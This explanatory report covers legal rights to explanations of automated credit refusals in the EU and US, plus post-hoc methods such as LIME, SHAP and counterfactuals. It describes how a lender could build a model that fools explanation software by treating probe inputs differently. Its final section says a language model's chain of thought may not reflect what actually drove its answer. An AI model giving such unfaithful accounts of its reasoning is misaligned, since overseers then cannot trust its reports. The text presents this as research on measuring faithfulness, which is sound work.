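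Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a company's trade secrets. The CJEU rejected this rule. The GDPR protects trade secrets, but that protection can't justify refusing a person all information, and member states can't set the outcome in advance for every case. A controller that considers part of an explanation secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and determines how much the person may see.

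Even a short explanation reveals part of the invented lender's scoring formula. If the letter states that the score would have been 572 without the missed payment, a reader can subtract and learn that the weight is −40. If the lender objects, an authority could let it write only that the applicant would have got the loan without the missed payment. The applicant would still learn what made the difference, but someone who knows the score and the threshold could infer only that the deduction is at least 38 points.

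When only the authority sees the formula, the person has to trust the authority to check that the explanation is accurate. The Vienna court had already noticed this weakness in its questions. This route also means more work for the authorities. The law firm A&O Shearman's commentary, *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, predicts further questions about when and how companies should consult them.

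### What a proof could add for CK

The words "actually applied" mean the law requires an explanation to be accurate. The equal weighting Dun & Bradstreet described seemed to lead to a good score, but the phone company had evidently acted on a bad one. The CJEU held that if the real assessment differed, Dun & Bradstreet had to let CK see it and explain the difference. But the court didn't adopt the expert's list, and it gave CK no way to check the answer herself.

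A zero-knowledge proof could supply part of that method. Suppose Dun & Bradstreet had published a commitment to its scoring program and attached to every score it sold a proof that the committed program computed the score from the person's data. CK could have asked for the score and proof that the phone company received and, with the right software, confirmed that the score came from the committed program and her own data. She wouldn't have needed the profiles of 25 other people, which the expert wanted for the same check.

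The claim about equal weighting would need a separate proof. In the notation used earlier, where w stands for the weights, x for the data, y for the score and c for the commitment, the company would have to show:

The prover knows weights w such that Com(w) = c, f_w(x) = y and w₁ = w₂ = … = wₙ.

If the weights in the committed program weren't equal, there could be no valid proof that they were. Even with a valid proof, someone would need to check the size of the inputs, because a factor measured in thousands can outweigh one measured in single units when both have the same weight.

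The proof must be tied to what the phone company received. If only CK received a proof, Dun & Bradstreet could commit to a second, harmless program, run it on her data and prove the good score it had reported to her. That proof would be valid even though the program had nothing to do with the refusal. To prevent this, the phone company would have to keep the score and the commitment it received, and CK or the authority would have to compare them with what she was sent.

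As in a discrimination case, a commitment would also assure an authority weighing trade secrets that the formula it received was the one used for CK. The authority would still have to decide how much of the formula CK may see.

Zero-knowledge proofs would not satisfy Article 15(1)(h) by themselves. The CJEU did not consider such proofs, but its objection to formulas and lists of steps applies to them even more strongly, because they deliberately hide the logic that a formula contains. Dun & Bradstreet would still have to write CK a plain explanation, and the proofs could then support the company's statements about the computation.

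### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for businesses, a person can ask the organisation using a high-risk AI system (the "deployer") for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The system must be for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

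Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. If the branch manager considers the score and then personally refuses the loan, Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply, but Article 86 could. The applicant could ask what part the score played and what else counted. The request goes to the lender even if a credit bureau calculated the score. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR already provides it for fully automated refusals, and the consumer credit directive does for some loans.

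It also applies only to AI systems. The Act's recitals exclude software that carries out rules written entirely by people, so the Act may not cover a scorecard whose weights were chosen by a credit committee. It is more likely to cover a scorecard trained on past loans.

It is doubtful whether a refused borrower can use Article 86 in December 2026. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment published on 24 July and in effect since 27 July (Kowalski, 2026) postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. The amendment's recitals, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, give the reason as delays in preparing standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities. The postponed sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the technical requirements (including the event logs of Article 12) and most duties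 of providers and deployers.

*Article 113*, an online copy of the amended timetable, lists the postponed sections, and Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, isn't among them. Mondaq's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that obligations the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their dates. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns companies not to assume a blanket extension. On a literal reading, then, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

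But the right in Article 86 exists only for high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is in a postponed section. One could reasonably argue that the right applies anyway, because Article 86 refers to Annex III directly and anyone can check whether a system is listed there. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems from the high-risk class, but never those that profile people, so credit scoring would stay in. The argument does require treating a system as high-risk before the rule that classifies it that way takes effect.

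The Act's transitional rule is a bigger obstacle. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were on the market before a certain date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte, the amendment also moved that date to the new deadline, December 2027. Any scoring system that a bank uses in December 2026 will have been on the market before then, so even if Article 86 formally applies, it seems to bind no private lender yet. Taken literally, the rule would exempt a lender even after December 2027 for as long as it left an old system essentially unchanged.

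A court might not go that far, because the amendment's recital on the transitional rule discusses product requirements such as certification and the obligations of providers, which could mean the rule was never meant to limit the rights of affected people. Legal commentary hasn't settled the matter. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a detailed account of the new dates by a privacy think tank, doesn't mention Article 86. Most likely, Article 86 formally applies but has no practical effect on a bank's refusal before 2 December 2027.

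The delay doesn't reduce people's existing rights under the GDPR, which the amended AI Act leaves unaffected apart from special rules on test environments and on using sensitive data to detect bias. A borrower refused by software can therefore ask for an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) now. The delay most hurts people refused by an employee who had a score but didn't simply follow it.

### The proposal to change the GDPR

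The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Its amendments to the AI Act became law in July 2026, but those on data protection are still under negotiation.

The Commission wanted to replace the right in Article 22 not to face automated decisions with a list of conditions under which a controller may make them. Its proposal would also have made clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, a loan applicant can argue that a bank with loan officers doesn't need to refuse people automatically, and the change would defeat that argument. The Commission also proposed letting controllers charge a fee for an Article 15 access request, or refuse it, when a person abuses the right for purposes other than data protection. A lender might try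 to use this rule against an applicant who wants the explanation mainly to get the loan.

The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, began to move away from part of this early in 2026. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the changes to Article 22 appeared to be gone from the Council's first compromise text. The Council kept revising its draft and announced an agreed position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position is only a mandate for negotiating with the European Parliament and the Commission, and Cornelißen (2026) stresses in *Daten-Omnibus* that every line can still change before the three agree.

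Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reported that Parliament had no position of its own by late October. Cornelißen expects one in February 2027. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments that members of Parliament have tabled to the data protection and online privacy parts of the Digital Omnibus. Agreement may be difficult, as Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in Parliament as still far apart.

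Access requests are among the points in dispute. Turki (2026), in an article listed on netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. As of December 2026, Articles 15 and 22 still have their original wording, and the two CJEU judgments still govern what a lender or credit bureau must tell the people it scores.

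## What credit law requires a lender to say

Congress made U.S. lenders give reasons in 1976, long before a court confirmed in 2025 that borrowers in the European Union can demand an explanation. The U.S. duty is narrower because it covers only credit, but it applies whether a computer or a loan officer made the decision.

### Reasons for the refusal and factors behind the score

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, religion, sex, marital status and age. It also requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, close an account, worsen its terms or decline to raise a credit limit. The lender can include the reasons in its letter, called an adverse action notice, or tell the applicant how to get them.

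The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, maintains the detailed rules in Regulation B. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) quotes the central requirement, that the statement "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". A lender may not simply refer to its internal standards or write that the applicant's score was too low. The letter that reads "532, refused" would therefore be unlawful in the United States, even if it included a valid proof that the approved scorecard produced the 532.

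The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds a separate duty for anyone who acts against a person because of something in a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file, so it also covers landlords, employers and insurers. According to CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), if they used a credit score, they must give the person the score and the key factors that lowered it, in order of their effect. The list generally has at most four factors, or five if the number of recent inquiries about the person is one of them. A lender must also disclose that it relied on information from outside its own files, so the applicant learns a little about the information's provenance and where to look for a wrong entry.

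Fulfilling one duty doesn't fulfil the other. The official commentary on Regulation B, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, gives the example of a credit report that shows overdue debts. If the lender refuses the loan because of those debts, it must give them as the reason, not just mention that it obtained a report. Listing the key factors that lowered the applicant's credit score isn't enough either, because the lender may have refused for some other reason. For example, a short credit history might be the main reason for a low bureau score, while the lender turned the applicant down over a debt ratio it calculated from a payslip.

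The CFPB's 2022 circular collects the purposes of the notice from court decisions and a 1976 Senate report. A federal appeals court wrote in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983) that the notice serves consumer protection and education. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal have less freedom to discriminate, a point an appeals court repeated in *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile* (2004). Applicants who know the reasons can try to improve their credit standing, or correct false information the lender relied on. Congress also expected the notices to increase competition between lenders.

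### Two rankings of the same three facts

Suppose the invented lender works under American law and keeps its figures in euros. It has only three factors to choose from, but their order of importance depends on a comparison outside the scorecard.

A typical applicant earns 30,000 euros, has a debt ratio of 0.30 and has missed no payments. Compared with that person, the refused applicant loses 40 points for the missed payment, 24 for debt and 4 for income. The lender could instead compare the applicant with the best values anyone can realistically have, say an income of 80,000 euros, no debts and no missed payments. This reverses the order, because the applicant then loses 2 × (80 − 28) = 104 points for income, 2 × 42 = 84 for debt and still 40 for the missed payment.

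Both lists are arithmetically correct, and the same run of the same scorecard supports both. A proof of computational integrity would establish only that the weights and the file give 532, so someone would still have to choose the comparison that determines which list belongs in the letter.

The commentary describes two methods that comply with the regulation. In both, the lender identifies the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average. The average can be for all applicants or only for those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either method.

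Comparing the applicant with a typical applicant gives nearly the same result as comparing with the average over all applicants. If one applicant in ten has missed a payment, the average for that factor is −4 instead of 0 and the shortfall is 36 instead of 40, which doesn't change the order of the reasons. The comparison with the best values uses no average and reverses the order for this applicant, so a lender would find it hard to defend its results as substantially similar.

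Measuring applicants against the best values would also produce unhelpful letters, because most of the lender's poorer applicants would get the same first reason. Anyone who earns 30,000 euros or less and has a debt ratio below 0.50 would see income listed first, whether or not they had missed a payment.

Even the two approved methods can disagree. Imagine that half of the people who only just pass earn 32,500 euros, have a debt ratio of 0.275 and have missed a payment. The other half earn 17,500 euros, have a ratio of 0.325 and have missed none. All of them score exactly 570. On average they gain 50 points for income and lose 60 for debt and 20 for missed payments. The refused applicant gains 56 for income and loses 84 for debt and 40 for missed payments, so debt is now the largest shortfall and income isn't a reason.

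| The applicant compared with | Missed payment | Debt ratio | Income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A typical applicant | 40 points short | 24 points short | 4 points short |
| People who only just pass | 20 points short | 24 points short | 6 points ahead |
| The best attainable values | 40 points short | 84 points short | 104 points short |

The choice of average hardly matters with three factors, since the lender can name everything that counted against the applicant. On a scorecard with twelve criteria, it can decide which factors the applicant hears about, because the commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The FCRA is even less precise, since it ranks key factors by their effect on the score without saying what comparison to use in measuring that effect.

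The commentary also requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually scored and to include every principal one. The lender must name a factor even if its connection with repaying a loan is unclear; the commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived there too briefly.

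The commentary also covers refusals that involve both software and an employee. If the scorecard alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the scorecard. If an applicant passed with 580 points and the branch manager then refused the loan after reading the file, the reasons must come from what the manager considered. If a score near the pass mark was sent to an employee, who then refused the loan, the reasons must come from both the scorecard and the employee's review.

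### What the CFPB told lenders about complex models

The commentary's two methods fit a scorecard, which assigns points to each factor. A neural network doesn't assign points this way, so a lender that uses one usually needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision by approximating or probing the model.

In May 2022 the CFPB issued a circular on lenders whose models are so complex that they can't identify the reasons for a refusal. It concluded that the duty to give specific reasons applies to every credit decision, whatever technology the lender used. A lender can't use its failure to understand its own model as a defence, and it may not make credit decisions with a model that prevents it from giving accurate reasons. In a footnote, the CFPB acknowledged that some lenders rely on post-hoc explanations but warned that these only approximate the model. The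 lender must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may not be possible for models that are hard to interpret.

On the CFPB's reading, a lender that can't find out which factors led to a refusal breaks the law, even if it runs its neural network inside an attested server, keeps a complete log and attaches a zero-knowledge proof to every score.

Regulation B comes with sample forms on which a lender can tick common reasons, such as an income too low for the amount of credit requested. In a second circular, issued in September 2023, the CFPB explained that ticking the closest reason isn't enough when the real one is different. Suppose an algorithm marks an applicant down because of their profession. Even if the lender believes that the profession predicts future income, a letter that gives "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably not comply, because it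 doesn't name the profession.

The same goes for reasons that are true but vague. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would likely be too general, and the lender would probably have to describe the type of shop or the goods. The circular cites a 2008 Federal Trade Commission complaint against the lender CompuCredit. The commission alleged that CompuCredit had reduced customers' credit lines partly because they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

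A footnote in the circular connects this strictness to the rule that lenders don't have to explain how a factor counted. A customer can guess how "overdue debts" relates to credit risk but not how "purchasing history" does, so an exact description is all they have to go on. Another footnote adds that the lender might comply with the notice rules by naming the night club and still violate ECOA if using that factor amounts to discrimination.

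### The withdrawal of the circulars

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives three reasons. The agency now wants to issue guidance only where doing so is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It is cutting back its enforcement, so it sees less need for guidance. It also doubts that anyone has a strong claim to rely on documents that were never binding. The notice describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", pending a review of each document. The agency's list of *Withdrawn Guidance* includes both circulars.

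The withdrawal did not change the law. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which supports lawyers acting for consumers, points out that the statutes, regulations and official commentaries remain as they were. Both sides accept that the circulars never had the force of law. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* (America's Credit Unions, 2025), written for lenders, also makes this point, and the 2023 circular itself states that it imposes no legal requirements.

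NCLC argues that lawyers can still use the reasoning in the withdrawn documents, because a court will judge it on its merits. A footnote in the notice criticises a 2023 opinion about fees for account information, so NCLC goes slightly too far in claiming that the notice criticises no specific interpretation. But the notice does not criticise the two circulars on reasons, and their main arguments rest on text that is still in force. Regulation B requires specific principal reasons, and the commentary requires those reasons to describe the factors actually scored. Neither makes an exception for complicated software. A court could read them more leniently than the CFPB did in 2022, but a lender that claims its model is too complex to explain would have to find support for an exception.

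Federal enforcement is now less likely, because the CFPB announced that it would not prioritise action against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance. State attorneys general, banking regulators and the Federal Trade Commission share some of the CFPB's enforcement work, and borrowers can sue, as Fischl and Treadway did.

Consumer advocates doubt that the banking regulators will fill the gap. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, has criticized new AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. According to Better Markets, the guidance doesn't address the risk that AI models turn down creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse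 credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. On paper, ECOA already guarantees specific reasons for all of these decisions, so the demand makes most sense as a call for somebody to check the reasons, or for explanations that contain more than a list of factors.

### Regulation B and Colorado in 2026

The CFPB changed Regulation B in 2026 but left its rules on giving reasons alone. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the agency published the final rule on 22 April, with an effective date of 21 July. The rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and removes every reference to disparate impact, which is discrimination in which a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than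 others. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

The change makes an accurate notice less useful to some applicants. Suppose a scorecard deducts points for a short time at an address, and immigrants lose more points this way than other people. A letter that names length of residence identifies a deduction an immigrant might challenge. Until July, the applicant could have cited Regulation B to argue that the deduction has an unlawful effect, even if nobody at the lender intended it. The CFPB now interprets ECOA as not allowing that argument.

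Courts may disagree. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington on 27 May, arguing that the agency exceeded its powers. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction to stop the rule from taking effect, according to American Banker's *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. On 29 October the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second lawsuit, in Massachusetts, which Rouzer (2026) announced for NCLC in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Both lawsuits are about the 2026 changes, so neither challenges the duty to give reasons.

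Colorado is adding its own duties. *Colorado Enacts Replacement for Artificial Intelligence Law* (2026), an alert from RMAI, an association of debt collection companies, reports that the governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May. The new law replaces a broader 2024 AI law that never took effect. From 1 January 2027, it will apply to automated technology that materially influences important decisions about consumers, including loan decisions.

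Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes. Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) also reports requirements for explanations after adverse outcomes and for meaningful human review. Particle News' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law* (2026) gives a 30-day deadline for a plain-language explanation. The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company may decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

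The right to see the data would help the hypothetical applicant more than a longer list of reasons. The data are three numbers, 28, 42 and 1, and a person who has never missed a payment could discover the error by asking what the 1 stands for.

### The European directive on consumer credit

The EU also has a law specific to credit, Directive 2023/2225. Article 18(8), which Lawplayer reproduces, applies when an assessment of creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The consumer can then ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. Consumers can also state their point of view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision, as Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II* explains. The lender must tell them about these rights.

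The word "involves" makes this right broader than the GDPR's, so it can help even an applicant whom the branch manager personally refused after considering the score. The right also partly fills the gap left by the delay to the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems.

The directive also limits what information the scoring rule can use. According to the European Parliament's summary, lenders must base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances, which must be necessary and proportionate to the loan. They can't use social networks as a source. An applicant who learns from the explanation that a factor has nothing to do with their finances would therefore have grounds to object to it.

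The right is very new. EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023) gives member states until 20 November 2025 to adopt the necessary national laws, which must apply from 20 November 2026. A directive works through national legislation, so what a borrower can demand in December 2026 depends on their country's law. If that country has missed the deadline, the borrower generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private bank.

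An American applicant gets the reasons for a refusal, or an offer of them, without having to ask first or show that software played any part. But federal law lets the lender leave out how the factors affected the decision, and the rules on notices don't require anyone to look at the application again. A European applicant has to ask, and can then expect an explanation of the logic and a review by a person. Unlike the American commentary, Article 18 doesn't prescribe averages for ranking the reasons. Such a rule is less necessary there, because the order would matter little to an applicant who had seen the deductions and the pass mark.

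### How much a short list is worth

A lawful American notice to the invented applicant could give just two reasons, a missed payment and the ratio of debt to income, but they would be a poor guide to getting credit. An applicant who followed them might pay off debts until the ratio was 0.30, the same as a typical applicant's. That would raise the score by 24 points to 556, and the lender would still refuse. The two reasons don't show that the missed payment alone made the difference, or that it stops counting after 24 months, so the applicant could get the loan by waiting. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* made this kind of objection to reasons in general.

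The stated reason is much better at exposing mistakes. If the missed payment belongs to a stranger with the same name, an applicant who reads "missed payment" knows at once that something is wrong, even without knowing about weights or averages. They also learn from the FCRA notice that the lender used an outside report.

This use of the notice depends heavily on how the lender chose the reasons. If the lender had compared the applicant with the best attainable values and kept the top two, the letter would have named income and debt. Both reasons are true, so the applicant would have had no cause to suspect an error in the file. The methods in the commentary use averages instead, and under either one the missed payment is among the top two, which leads the applicant to the error.

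A list of reasons also makes it harder to hide a pretext. A loan officer who turns people away because of their religion has to write down some other reason. If the letter gives an income of 28,000 euros as the reason, a court can check whether the lender approved similar applicants who earned the same. The applicant can't see the other applicants' files, but a court can order the lender to produce them. The letter also commits the lender to a reason before it sees the applicant's evidence. Otherwise, the lender could wait for that evidence and then pick the excuse that fitted best.

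The reply to the critics is weaker when the rule itself is the problem. A scorecard that disadvantages immigrants by counting length of residence would still produce accurate letters. Showing the pattern would require the results of many applicants, and the CFPB has removed the legal argument for such cases from Regulation B.

The critics are right that the lists give poor advice, but that doesn't make them useless or justify letting lenders drop them. A better notice would keep the reasons and add a counterfactual of the kind the CJEU suggested. Regulation B allows lenders to add one but doesn't require it.

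## How explanations are computed, and what proving one adds

A lender whose model doesn't assign points to each fact has to compute the reasons for its decisions with a post-hoc method. Different methods can give different reasons, even for a model that is easy to understand.

Suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a single rule that refuses applicants who have missed a payment *and* have a debt ratio above 0.40, and approves everyone else. The rule refuses our applicant, who has one missed payment and a ratio of 0.42. Neither fact would have led to a refusal without the other. In the formulas below, f(x) is 1 if the model refuses the file x and 0 if it approves it.

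### LIME: a simple model around one case

LIME (short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) works with any model, because it needs only the model's answers. It tries out many small changes to one person's file and fits a simple formula to the results. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, set out the algorithm, which goes roughly like this:

1. Make n altered copies of the file, z₁ to zₙ, by changing its values at random.
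2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real file: πᵢ = exp(−distance(x, zᵢ)² / σ²).
4. Find the coefficients b that make this sum as small as possible: Σ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − b·zᵢ)² + α(|b₁| + |b₂| + …).
5. Report the largest coefficients as the explanation.

The first part of the sum in step 4 measures how far the simple formula b·z is from the model's answers, with nearby copies counting most. The second part penalises large coefficients, so unimportant features (the facts a model uses) drop out of the explanation. The lender chooses σ, which sets how close a copy must be to count heavily, and α, which sets the strength of the penalty.

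Four copies are enough to try this on the two-condition rule, with equal weights and no penalty. Two copies have the missed payment and two don't. Within each pair, the ratio is 0.41 in one copy and 0.43 in the other. The model refuses both copies with the missed payment and approves the other two. The best simple formula has a coefficient of 1 for the missed payment and 0 for the ratio, so the lender would tell the applicant that only the missed payment counted.

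If the ratios are 0.32 and 0.52, the model refuses only the copy with both the missed payment and the higher ratio. The best formula adds 0.5 for the missed payment and 0.5 for the higher ratio, so the letter would name both.

The two cases have the same rule and the same applicant, and differ only in the size of the changes. The first letter is worse for the applicant, who wouldn't learn from it that a ratio of 0.40 would have been enough to get the loan. Samples can also be too narrow to explain anything. Yadav and colleagues warn that an explanation is empty if the file is so far from any threshold that the model gives the same answer for every copy.

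### Shapley values: sharing out the credit

In 1953, the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a game among players who contributed jointly. Explanation software applies his method by treating the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. SHAP is the best-known family of such programs.

The method needs a reference person to compare the applicant with. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference person's. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

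φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The formula is easier to understand as a procedure. Start with the reference person's file and change the features to the applicant's values one by one, noting how much the output changes at each step. Do this in every possible order. The Shapley value of a feature is its average change.

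The reference person has no missed payment and a ratio of 0.30. If the missed payment is added first, the decision stays an approval until the ratio changes to 0.42. If the ratio changes first, the decision stays an approval until the missed payment is added. Each feature causes the whole change in one order and none of it in the other, so each gets a Shapley value of one half. The two values add up to 1, the full difference between the applicant's refusal and the reference person's approval.

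On the original scorecard, the order makes no difference, because a missed payment lowers the score by 40 points whenever it enters the calculation. Against the typical applicant described earlier, the Shapley values therefore equal the scorecard's deductions of 40, 24 and 4 points.

Changing either feature alone reverses the refusal, though an applicant who reads "missed payment one half, debt one half" might think it gets them only halfway to a loan. If the lender had a stricter rule and refused anyone with a missed payment *or* a ratio above 0.40, the values would again be one half each, because whichever feature changed first would bring about the refusal. An applicant refused under that rule would need to fix both problems, but would receive the same explanation as an applicant who needs to fix only one.

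Shapley values also take a lot of computing. Two features have four possible sets, but 20 have 1,048,576. Unless the model's structure allows a shortcut, as a decision tree's does, the software uses a sample of the sets, so somebody has to choose more settings.

### Counterfactuals: the nearest approval

A counterfactual tells the applicant directly what would have reversed the refusal. To compute one, software searches for a file x′ that solves this problem:

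make distance(x, x′) as small as possible, subject to f(x′) = 0

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* defines a counterfactual explanation so that everything except the changed facts stays the same. The explanation describes how the decision depends on the facts in the file without describing the inside of the model.

The two-condition rule has two simple counterfactuals. The applicant would have got the loan without the missed payment, or with a ratio of 0.40. The second is more useful because the applicant can't undo a missed payment. The article recognises that the smallest change isn't always the most helpful, and that it matters whether a person can change the fact. It suggests giving people several counterfactuals.

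Which change is "smallest" also depends on how the software measures distance. The applicant on the scorecard was 38 points short. Suppose each 1,000 euros of income or percentage point of the debt ratio counts as one step. If the software adds up the steps, raising the income to 47,000 euros takes 19 steps to reach a passing score, and so does lowering the ratio to 0.23. If it measures in a straight line, as on a map, the nearest passing file lies between the two, with an income of 37,500 euros and a ratio of 0.325. That file is 9.5 steps away on each measure, or about 13.4 in a straight line. All three statements are true, but the applicant would make different changes depending on which one the software gave.

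Holding everything else constant can also mislead, because a person who earns more and owes the same has a lower debt ratio. Our applicant's debts take 11,760 euros a year, so an income of about 36,900 euros would bring the score to 570. The figure of 47,000 euros is correct for the formula but more than 10,000 euros too high as advice. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* suggests that software can change related variables together, such as income and career, but somebody has to specify which variables are related and how.

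### When the lender chooses the explanation

All these choices suit a lender that wants to avoid lawsuits. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative situations from adversarial ones. In a cooperative situation, everybody wants the same thing from an explanation, as when engineers look for faults in their own model. In an adversarial one, the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. For example, a bank that refuses a loan expects that the customer may use the explanation against it, so it would prefer one that nobody can contest.

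Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank can usually get such an explanation without lying. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so there is nothing to check an explanation against except a few basic requirements, such as that it depends on the model at all. The bank can choose the method, its settings, the exact model and the data used for comparison. Their experiments show how much each choice matters:

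- Four methods explained the same model's prediction about the same person's income. SHAP gave a lot of credit to the first feature in the file, while another method, DiCE, gave the most to the ninth.
- On a public set of German credit records, a common type of model had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.
- Two models agreed on 94 percent of their predictions about diabetes patients, but SHAP explained them differently even for a patient on whom they agreed.
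- In an artificial example with two groups of people, SHAP gave almost all the credit to one feature when it compared a person with their own group, and to another when it compared them with everyone.

The two-condition rule is simple enough that we can see how the comparison does this. The table gives our applicant's Shapley values against three possible reference people, all of whom the lender would approve.

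| Reference person | Missed payment | Debt ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No missed payment, ratio 0.30 | one half | one half |
| No missed payment, ratio 0.45 | 1 | 0 |
| Missed payment, ratio 0.30 | 0 | 1 |

Software normally averages over many reference people, so each factor's share of the explanation depends on who is in the group. If 60 percent are like the first person, 30 percent like the second and 10 percent like the third, the missed payment gets 0.6 and the debt ratio 0.4. A lender that wanted to draw attention to debt could justify including more customers like the third. The American rules on refusal letters limit this by prescribing averages, but the GDPR has no such rule.

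A plausible explanation isn't good evidence that a model works. Bordt and colleagues trained a model that recognised breast cancer with 96 percent accuracy, then trained the same kind of model on randomly assigned diagnoses. The two models' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner should ignore the bank's explanations. Anyone who checks whether an explanation fits the model must be able to run the model, and so can test directly whether it treats people badly. If lawmakers are unwilling to leave the bank so much discretion, they see no solution except to forbid models that can't be read. They expect readable models to be harder to misrepresent, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this in adversarial situations.

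This is good advice for a regulator but of little use to an applicant, who has only one file and one decision. The argument is also less damaging to counterfactuals than to LIME and SHAP. The hundred counterfactuals in the German data don't contradict one another, since each correctly describes a change that would have led to a different result. A bank can choose the ones that suit it and may well leave out the one that would interest a court. But each one it sends is a definite claim about the model that is either true or false.

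A dishonest bank can also build a model that misleads the explanation software. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial files, many of them unlike any real applicant's, and the bank can choose how the model treats those files without affecting any customers. Suppose each file includes a person's income, yearly debt payments and debt ratio. In a real file, the ratio can be calculated from the other two numbers. LIME changes all three separately, so in almost every copy they don't match. The bank could build a model that refuses real applicants because of their postcode but goes by income whenever the three numbers don't match. LIME would report that income mattered most and postcode hardly at all. Bordt and colleagues cite researchers who have built models that fool explanation methods in this general way. A code review could in principle catch such a trick, but it would be much harder to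 object to a bank that had simply picked, from several accurate models, the one with the most convenient explanations.

### What language models write about their reasons

A language model that reads loan files can give reasons for its decisions without these methods, by writing them out. Many models now write a chain of thought, a text in which they work towards an answer before giving it. How well that text explains the answer depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what actually drove the model's output. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns that the text may contain reasoning that isn't the model's own, or leave out something that affected the answer.

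Researchers can test whether a model relied on its written reasoning by changing or removing that reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several tests from earlier work. One asks the model for an answer without any reasoning, and another replaces the reasoning with filler. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning. Other tests reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, which should not change the answer, or insert a mistake, which should affect it.

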